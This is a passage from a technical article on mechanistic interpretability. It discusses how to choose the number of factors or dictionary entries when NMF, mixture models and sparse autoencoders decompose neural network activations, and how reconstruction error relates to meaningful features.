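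Keeping K at eight shows that the same number can work in one network and fail in another, but not that a different number would also have failed. An agent that has memorised 100 levels may rely on many small details, which eight factors would have to merge. The rating criteria may also have counted against a correct decomposition. Raters expected background objects to be irrelevant, but an agent that has memorised its levels could be using the background to tell where it is.

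### Factorising attributions instead of activations

The eight features came from attributions, which estimate how much each activation raised or lowered the agent's predicted chance of finishing the level. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers stacked the positive and negative parts as separate rows before applying NMF. They found that when K was small, factorising attributions usually gave more relevant features than factorising activations, because an activation can be large without affecting the prediction.

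In their examples, 16 factors fitted to activations included several for the ends of platforms and a few for the edges of the screen. Four factors fitted to attributions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The researchers compared those four with the first four of the 16 activation factors. NMF factors aren't nested, so the first four of 16 are not what NMF would find with K = 4, and the comparison puts the activations at a disadvantage.

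With both kinds of input, most factors were close to single channels. The layer had only 32 channels, so NMF was mainly selecting the important ones. An analyst can check this by comparing each factor with the individual neurons. If they nearly match, K just sets how many neurons to display, and choosing what to factorise may matter more than adjusting K.

The researchers also tested two factors by changing the network. When they edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw factor, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with almost no change in other failures. The agent was therefore using the factor. But the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible, so the factor was incomplete and the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

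### The error that remains in large SAEs

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary improves the fit, but the error falls slowly and seems to approach a constant above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what the remaining error consists of, using a large collection of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations from each model.

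For each SAE, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the original activation. They reasoned that a feature missing from the dictionary still has its own direction in the activation, so a linear map can recover its contribution to the error. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. They called the rest nonlinear error.

In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active entries per token. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more active entries per token reduced the nonlinear part. So when an SAE fits badly, it may need more active entries per token rather than a larger dictionary.

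Engels and colleagues also checked whether the encoder was choosing the wrong entries. They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of entries for each token. This lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which is hard to explain if the smaller ones' only problem was having too few entries.

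It is less certain whether the nonlinear error is fundamentally different from the linear error. New SAEs trained separately on each part performed only slightly differently. They left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both parts also harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. The fitted curves suggest that some of the linear error would remain even with an arbitrarily large dictionary, so missing features don't account for all of it.

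Some of the nonlinear error comes from outside the layer. In the one SAE tested, SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of this error. The effect is small, but it fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that some content only makes sense in light of earlier layers.

### Regions instead of directions

If adding factors improves the fit only slowly, a different kind of decomposition may help more. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides activation space into K regions. Each region has a centre, like a k-means cluster, plus a few local directions along which its activations vary. The paper uses ten local directions per region and trains on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection.

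They then measured the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Activation scale differs between layers, so the figures are only comparable within a row.

| Layer | k-means, 1,000 | k-means, 32,000 | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
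| Gemma, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions fits at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters in every row. It stores 11,000 vectors, compared with 32,000 for k-means, although it has ten adjustable numbers for each token and k-means has none. An analyst who tried only k-means would have seen the error fall with every increase in K and might have kept adding clusters, when adding local directions would have helped more.

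In the MFA results, each doubling of the number of regions reduced the error at Gemma's layer 6 by about 6.5% between 1,000 and 8,000 regions and by about 5.5% between 8,000 and 32,000, which is only a slight slowdown. The slowdown is clearer at layer 18, from 4.8% to 2.2%. Shafran and colleagues see diminishing returns because the error fell more in the first step than in the second, but the first step multiplies the number of regions by eight and the second only by four.

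They also state that SAEs had lower error in all settings, but in their own figures MFA had lower error at Llama's layer 8 with every K, and at Gemma's layer 18 with 32,000 regions. The Llama result is strange, since even 1,000 k-means clusters had less than a third of the SAE's error. A few outlier tokens that the SAE handles badly could produce such a result, so it would be worth checking the errors token by token before concluding that the other methods are better.

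Optimisation also mattered for MFA. When Shafran and colleagues kept K and the method the same but started from random centres instead of k-means clusters, training often ended in a poor solution with the centres bunched together.

They describe one failure as "inherent to the model class". If an activation lies in a region that was rare or absent in the training data, MFA assigns it to the nearest learned region, even if the fit is poor. A larger K covers the training data more finely but won't reliably cover regions missing from it. More varied training data could help, so the problem is partly the data. SAEs have a similar weakness, as Delisle and Tan found when they left outlier tokens out of training. The Wikipedia test is weak evidence of how serious this is for MFA, because The Pile includes Wikipedia.

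The method that fitted better wasn't always easier to interpret. The SAEs had lower error than MFA at three of the four layers, but 29% of their reconstruction was interpretable to annotators, compared with 96% for MFA with 8,000 regions, averaged over the layers and weighted by size. The two percentages come from different tests, though. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the context, while annotators judged MFA's local part by comparing the activation with its neighbours.

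### Checks to run, in order

An analyst with a poor result can work through the following checks, which begin with the fit and then turn to readability.

1. Compute the residual for each row. If a few rows account for most of it, look at the data before changing K. The cause may be outliers or a rare kind of input. In CoinRun, for example, unusual frames often left a lot of attribution outside the NMF factors, perhaps because there were too few such frames to influence the fit.

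2. Take the SVD of the same matrix and add up the squared singular values after the first K. If the total is close to the NMF residual, no other method with K factors can do much better, and only a larger K will improve the fit.

3. If the NMF residual is much higher than that total, run NMF from many starts. A best run far below the others means that the optimiser was failing. If all the runs end at about the same residual, the optimiser is a less likely cause, though they could all be missing a better solution.

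4. If a gap remains, fit semi-NMF with the same K, and NMF with a few more factors. If semi-NMF closes the gap, non-negativity was the cause. If extra NMF factors close it too, the analyst can choose whichever set is easier to read.

5. For an SAE, skip the SVD and compare dictionaries of different sizes with the same number of active entries per token. If the error stops falling, a larger dictionary is not the answer. Then allow more active entries, and try a stronger encoder on the same dictionary. An improvement from the encoder alone means that the dictionary was adequate and the SAE was choosing its entries badly.

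6. Score the decomposition on inputs from a new source. If the error is much higher there than on held-out inputs from the original source, the fit needs more varied data. Adding factors without adding data is unlikely to help.

7. If the fit is good but the factors are unreadable, refit with half and with twice as many. An unreadable factor that splits into readable ones at the larger K was a mixture, so K was too small. Near-duplicates that merge at the smaller K suggest that it was too large. If a factor comes back equally unreadable every time, the number is probably not the problem.

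8. Make a small change to the input, such as removing a chess piece, and see where the factor's weights change. If they change mainly at squares with no connection to that piece, the heat map is misleading and no choice of K will correct it.

9. Try to predict the factor's weights from the factors of an earlier layer. If a few readable factors predict them well, the unreadable one is probably a combination of those, and the analyst can describe it that way.

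10. Apply the same method, with the same K and at the same layer, to a network of the same design trained on more varied data. Readable factors there would point to the original network or its training as the cause. This check comes last because it may require training a second network.

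## Does a better fit give more meaningful factors?

A better fit sometimes comes with more meaningful factors, but neither guarantees the other. The method with the lowest error often gives less stable or less useful factors than one that fits slightly worse. In SAEs, one common setting can lower the error by making the features wrong.

### PCA, k-means and NMF at the same K

Fel and colleagues measured sparsity and stability as well as reconstruction error when they decomposed the activations of three image networks. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. For stability, they ran each method on separate subsets of 1,000 images, paired the factors from different subsets and measured how much the directions in each pair differed. The table compares the three methods on each network.

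| Measure | Network | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Share of zero weights | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Difference between subsets (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
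| | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In k-means, each row has a single non-zero weight, so the share of zeros is 1 − 1/K, and a share of 0.95 implies that K was about 20. PCA needs all 20 factors to describe any row, while NMF needs about 11 on ResNet50 and 6 or 7 on the other two networks. NMF's error is 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, which seems a small increase in exchange for a much shorter description.

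The stability scores probably exaggerate how unstable PCA is. The factors from NMF and k-means have no negative entries here, so any two point in broadly similar directions, and even a badly matched pair scores fairly well. Principal components are perpendicular, so a badly matched pair gets close to the worst possible score. Two components with nearly equal variance can also mix when the data change slightly, even though the plane they span stays the same.

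Another score measured how far each reconstruction lay from the nearest real activation. PCA had the lowest error but did worst on this score for all three networks, partly because it can produce negative values, which the layer never does.

Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the best compromise, and they consider its factors particularly easy to interpret. But they did not measure interpretability in this comparison. They showed one example, with photographs of rabbits, and otherwise relied on earlier studies with human participants, including those in the ICE and CRAFT papers.

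### More factors from the same 200 sentences

Shafran and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied K. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They recorded MLP activations on these 200 sentences at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, then fitted semi-NMF with 100, 200, 300 and 400 factors.

They scored each factor on "concept detection". GPT-4o-mini described the factor from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the factor and any token's activations. The score is

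$$S=\log\frac{\text{average for the fitting sentences}}{\text{average for the neutral sentences}},$$

so a factor scores above zero if it responds more strongly to the concept in its description. With K = 100, more than three quarters of the factors did so across the layers and models.

Larger values of K generally gave higher scores. The clearest exception was layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where scores fell as K grew. Shafran and colleagues tentatively suggest that K may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer. The sentences were the same at every layer, so this would mean that layer 12 separates fewer of the patterns in them than other layers do. Alternatively, the algorithm may have found worse solutions there at high K. This is less likely because three ways of initializing it gave similar scores on Llama, but Shafran and colleagues didn't report the same test for Gemma.

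The score's general rise with K also may not mean that the factors are becoming more meaningful. With 400 factors, there are two for every sentence and 20 for every concept the sentences were meant to illustrate. One published factor responds to the word "resonate". A factor that narrow gets a narrow description, and a language model can easily write sentences that do or don't match it. The score doesn't penalize splitting a concept into fragments or finding it twice, so it could keep rising after the extra factors stop being useful.

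Shafran and colleagues also tested steering, which means adding a factor to the model's activations and checking whether the generated text moves towards the described concept. Semi-NMF's factors steered the text better than SAE features did. But they ran this test only at K = 100, so while the sweep shows that factors became easier to recognise as K grew, it doesn't show whether the model relied on them more.

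### Broad factors and narrow ones

If narrow factors are fragments of broader ones, we should be able to put them back together. Shafran and colleagues did this by decomposing the activations into 400 factors, then decomposing those factors into 200, those into 100, and those into 50. In GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about time, factors for single days merged into factors for the weekend and for the middle or end of the week, and then into one factor for days in general.

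They tested this structure by intervening on GPT-2 Large. Some neurons were prominent in the factors for all seven days, while others were prominent in the factor for only one day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven day names as the next word, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. The model therefore seems to use both a general concept, "day of the week", and specific ones such as "Tuesday", so finding only one of these levels at a given K does not necessarily mean that K is wrong.

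A broader test on 873 sentences compared the words that broad and narrow factors promote. In Llama-3.1-8B, a broad factor also promoted 46% of the words that its narrower parts promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated factors. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 37% and 0%. The procedure builds each narrow factor as a mixture of broad ones, which makes some of this overlap automatic, so the experiment with day names is stronger evidence.

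SAE researchers see the same thing in reverse and call it feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 example from Bricken and colleagues. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask and colleagues tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting entries from a large SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the error fell, the entry carried information that the small SAE lacked. Entries that raised the error carried information the small SAE already represented, so the reconstruction now included it twice. These entries could instead replace the old ones they resembled. On average, both the additions and the swaps improved the fit. A drop in error after enlarging a dictionary can therefore come from new content, finer versions of old content, or both.

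Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified entries by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, an entry counted as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This threshold is only a rough guide. The "blue square" entry described earlier has a similarity of 0.71 to "blue", so it would narrowly count as old. An entry that combines three features in the same way has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as new even though it adds nothing.

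Small SAEs trained on the dictionary directions of larger ones broke down an entry for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

From these results they argue that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and many entries in large ones can be divided. They advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They think making SAEs bigger is unlikely to find canonical features, but they leave open the possibility that such features exist.

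Shafran and colleagues view splitting more favourably. Semi-NMF finds broad and narrow versions of a concept without any SAE training, so they think splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because splitting "day" into the seven days of the week can follow a division in the model, while merging "blue" and "square" into "blue square" may happen only because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Both changes can lower the SAE's training objective, so the objective can't be used to tell them apart.

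### Fitting 500 concepts and showing a few

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) judged concepts by whether they help an observer predict a classifier's decisions. The observers were language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. Each received a description of a text classification task, the important concepts for each class and, in some versions, 20 examples of the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts in each set of 40, so solving the task correctly was not enough to predict its decisions.

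They tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts, and used separate texts to choose the best number for each method and dataset. The best number was "often very high", which they attribute to showing GPT-4o-mini only the most important concepts.

For each class, they divided every concept's importance by the total for all concepts, and showed only the concepts whose share exceeded 0.05 for at least one class. The shares add up to 1, so no class can have more than 19 concepts above the threshold, whatever K is. With K = 500, most of the concepts are not shown. Fitting so many presumably helps because the few shown can be more specific, where K = 10 would have merged them with others.

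This works only if a few concepts matter much more than the rest. If 50 concepts were equally important for every class, each would have a share of 0.02 and none would be passed to GPT-4o-mini. The result therefore supports fitting many factors and ranking them, but gives no reason to show a person 500 factors.

The final ranking used each method's best K. NMF came first, followed by SAEs and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA and SVD came last, ranking below no explanation at all, even though SVD does well on several measures of fit. Still, across the methods, the rankings tended to agree with measures of how well the concepts preserved the activations and the classifier's output, and to disagree with measures of complexity.

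Poché and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seemed to ignore the concepts and answer from general knowledge. They acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently. NMF and ICA sometimes ran out of time at high K, so their best values of K could be even higher than the experiment could show. NMF could run only on two classifiers that had extra training to make their activations non-negative.

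### A lower error from the wrong features

In an SAE, the number of entries active per token (L0) matters as well as the dictionary size. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off in which more active entries give a better fit and fewer give a simpler description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it lower corrupts the features.

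One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features in 100 dimensions. The features were correlated, and on average 11 were active at a time. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With L0 set to 5, every entry was a mixture of several features. With L0 set to 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many entries were still correct.

At L0 = 5, the SAE with mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, limited to the same 5 active entries, had an error of 4.88. Choosing by fit would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

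A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "umbrella" and "rain", and 80% of the tokens with "umbrella" also have "rain". The SAE may use only one entry per token, and it activates its "umbrella" entry with weight 1 on all these tokens. If that entry also contains an amount a of "rain", the average squared error is

$$0.8(1-a)^2+0.2a^2.$$

The correct entry has a = 0 and an error of 0.8, but the error is lowest at a = 0.8, where it is 0.16. The SAE has no room to represent rain separately, so training lowers the error by mixing rain into the umbrella entry. The entry then indicates rain even on the 20% of tokens that have none.

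Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite mixture, in which the entry for one feature contains a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is an entry for French poetry with a negative amount of Harry Potter. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so this could affect nearly every entry.

Bad luck in training doesn't explain the mixing. In a smaller test with two features active on average, they started an SAE from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

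To find the right L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixed directions share components, so the average should be lowest when L0 is correct. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it indicated was also where SAE features did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a known property of the text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

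The result for Gemma is encouraging, but there is a correct L0 only if the layer has a definite list of features. If "Tuesday" and "day of the week" are both reasonable features, a token could have one or two active, and the correct number depends on the level of detail the analyst wants. Even so, it's safer to start with L0 too high than too low. In the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 still found the right features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

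### Features that matter but explain little variance

Squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the network relies on most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, using tasks designed so that the features mattered equally. Easy features still explained more of the variance in the learned activations than hard ones.

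Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. In a test of this, some networks trained on the hard feature until they had mastered it, and only then was the easy one introduced. The gap shrank, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The easy feature also had a head start, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network's penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy.

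*Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) gives a second reason. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways that are not simple rearrangements of each other, and using several at once spreads the feature's variance over many directions. For example, to detect "exactly one of A and B", some neurons could respond to A without B, others to B without A, and others to combinations that are useful only alongside the first two. A linear feature such as "A is present" can use a single direction.

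A rule that keeps only the largest factors can miss an important feature whose variance is spread over many directions. Suppose an easy feature explains 40% of the variance along one direction, and an equally important hard feature explains 5%, spread evenly over ten directions, so that each adds only 0.5%. A cutoff at the elbow would probably keep the easy feature and drop the hard one, and the analyst might conclude that the network makes little use of the hard feature.

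A feature's frequency in the data and its position in a sequence produced similar biases. These experiments used tasks with known features, so they don't measure how large the bias is in a language model. But they are consistent with the earlier result that the 50 directions with the most variance in OLMo-2 and Pythia were nearly useless by themselves for answering science questions.

### Good scores from untrained networks

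A stricter test of explained variance is to run the same decomposition on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. They randomized all the parameters in some copies, kept the trained token embeddings in others, and also used the models as they were before training.

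In many settings, SAEs on the random copies explained about as much variance as SAEs on the trained model, and their features seemed about as easy to interpret. Interpretability was measured by having a language model write a description of each feature, then use it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions were closest in the larger models. In the smallest model, the trained version scored higher.

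The scores did fall when Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every position, so that a word never had the same vector twice. The descriptions then worked hardly better than chance, and the explained variance was often far lower. So a consistent vector for each word seems to be enough for a fairly good score, even if the network has learned nothing.

This may happen because most features in the random copies responded to just one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Simple features are easy to learn when the dictionary is large. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, or about 262,000 for the largest model, while Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's SAEs had about 33,000 entries, fewer than one per token, which might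 be one reason the random copies did worse there.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something of interest in trained models. A random network still transforms its input, and an SAE may describe that transformation correctly. They also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend reporting the scores for the trained model and a random copy side by side. An explained variance ratio of 85% is stronger evidence that the SAE captures learned structure if the random copy reaches only 40% than if it reaches 83%.

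### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

An analyst can also judge a decomposition by its effect on the network's output. ICE's fidelity test does this by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction and comparing the new output with the original.

The difference from squared error is easiest to see in a classifier's penultimate layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If r is the vector of those weights and e is the reconstruction error for one input, replacing the activations changes the score by exactly

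$$r\cdot e.$$

The squared residual depends on the whole length of e, while the class score depends only on the part of e along r. Fel and colleagues give the example of photographs of St Bernards, where grass may account for much of the activation without affecting whether the network recognises the dog.

In the invented layer with six tokens, NMF with two factors explains 85% of the variance but reconstructs cats and dogs identically, as (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Suppose the next layer separates them by subtracting neuron 3 from neuron 2. The difference should be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but it is 0 for both when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This change in the output shows that a third factor is needed, even though the elbow method excluded it.

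For language models, a common version compares the prediction loss L when the layer is left unchanged, when its activations are replaced with the reconstruction, and when they are all set to zero.

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

(Heap and colleagues describe their score as the fraction on the right, without subtracting it from one.) If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros, the loss recovered is 95%.

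Like the explained variance ratio, this score depends on its baseline. Setting a layer to zero usually raises the loss enormously, so even a flawed reconstruction can score well. If replacing every activation with the layer's average gave a loss of 7.0, the same reconstruction would recover only 90% measured from that baseline. Gao and colleagues reported that their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss measured from the zero baseline. But GPT-4's loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

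The score is also an average over the chosen texts. If the reconstruction ruins one prediction in a thousand, raising the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.005. The loss also depends only on the probability of the word that came next, so the probabilities of other words can change without affecting it. Comparing all the output probabilities, for example with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, detects those changes. Poché and colleagues included this measure among their tests of fit.

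Adding factors doesn't always improve the output either. Suppose the next layer adds two neurons together, and the reconstruction is 1 too high on the first and 1 too low on the second. The errors cancel, so the output is correct. Adding a factor that corrects only the first error halves the squared reconstruction error but makes the output 1 too low. A curve of output error against K can therefore have bumps that the optimiser didn't cause.

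Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered makes sense only for a trained model. A random model predicts so badly that its loss is very poor with or without the reconstruction. The random copies therefore can't serve as a baseline for loss recovered, as they can for explained variance.

The most serious limitation is that the output depends only on the reconstruction WH, and different factors can have the same product. For example, SVD and NMF both reconstruct the invented layer exactly at K = 3, so no measure based on the whole reconstruction can distinguish between their factors.

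To compare semi-NMF fairly with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs with 100 entries each and selected the best by KL divergence, which measures an SAE's effect on the model's output. On Llama, but not on Gemma, they also used sparsity to select them. The selected SAEs still did worse than semi-NMF with 100 factors at concept detection and steering. SAEs this small are hard to train on 200 sentences, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, but selecting these SAEs by their effect on the output was not enough to get good features.

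Testing the factors themselves requires changing them one at a time, as Shafran and colleagues did with the days of the week and the CoinRun researchers did with buzzsaws.
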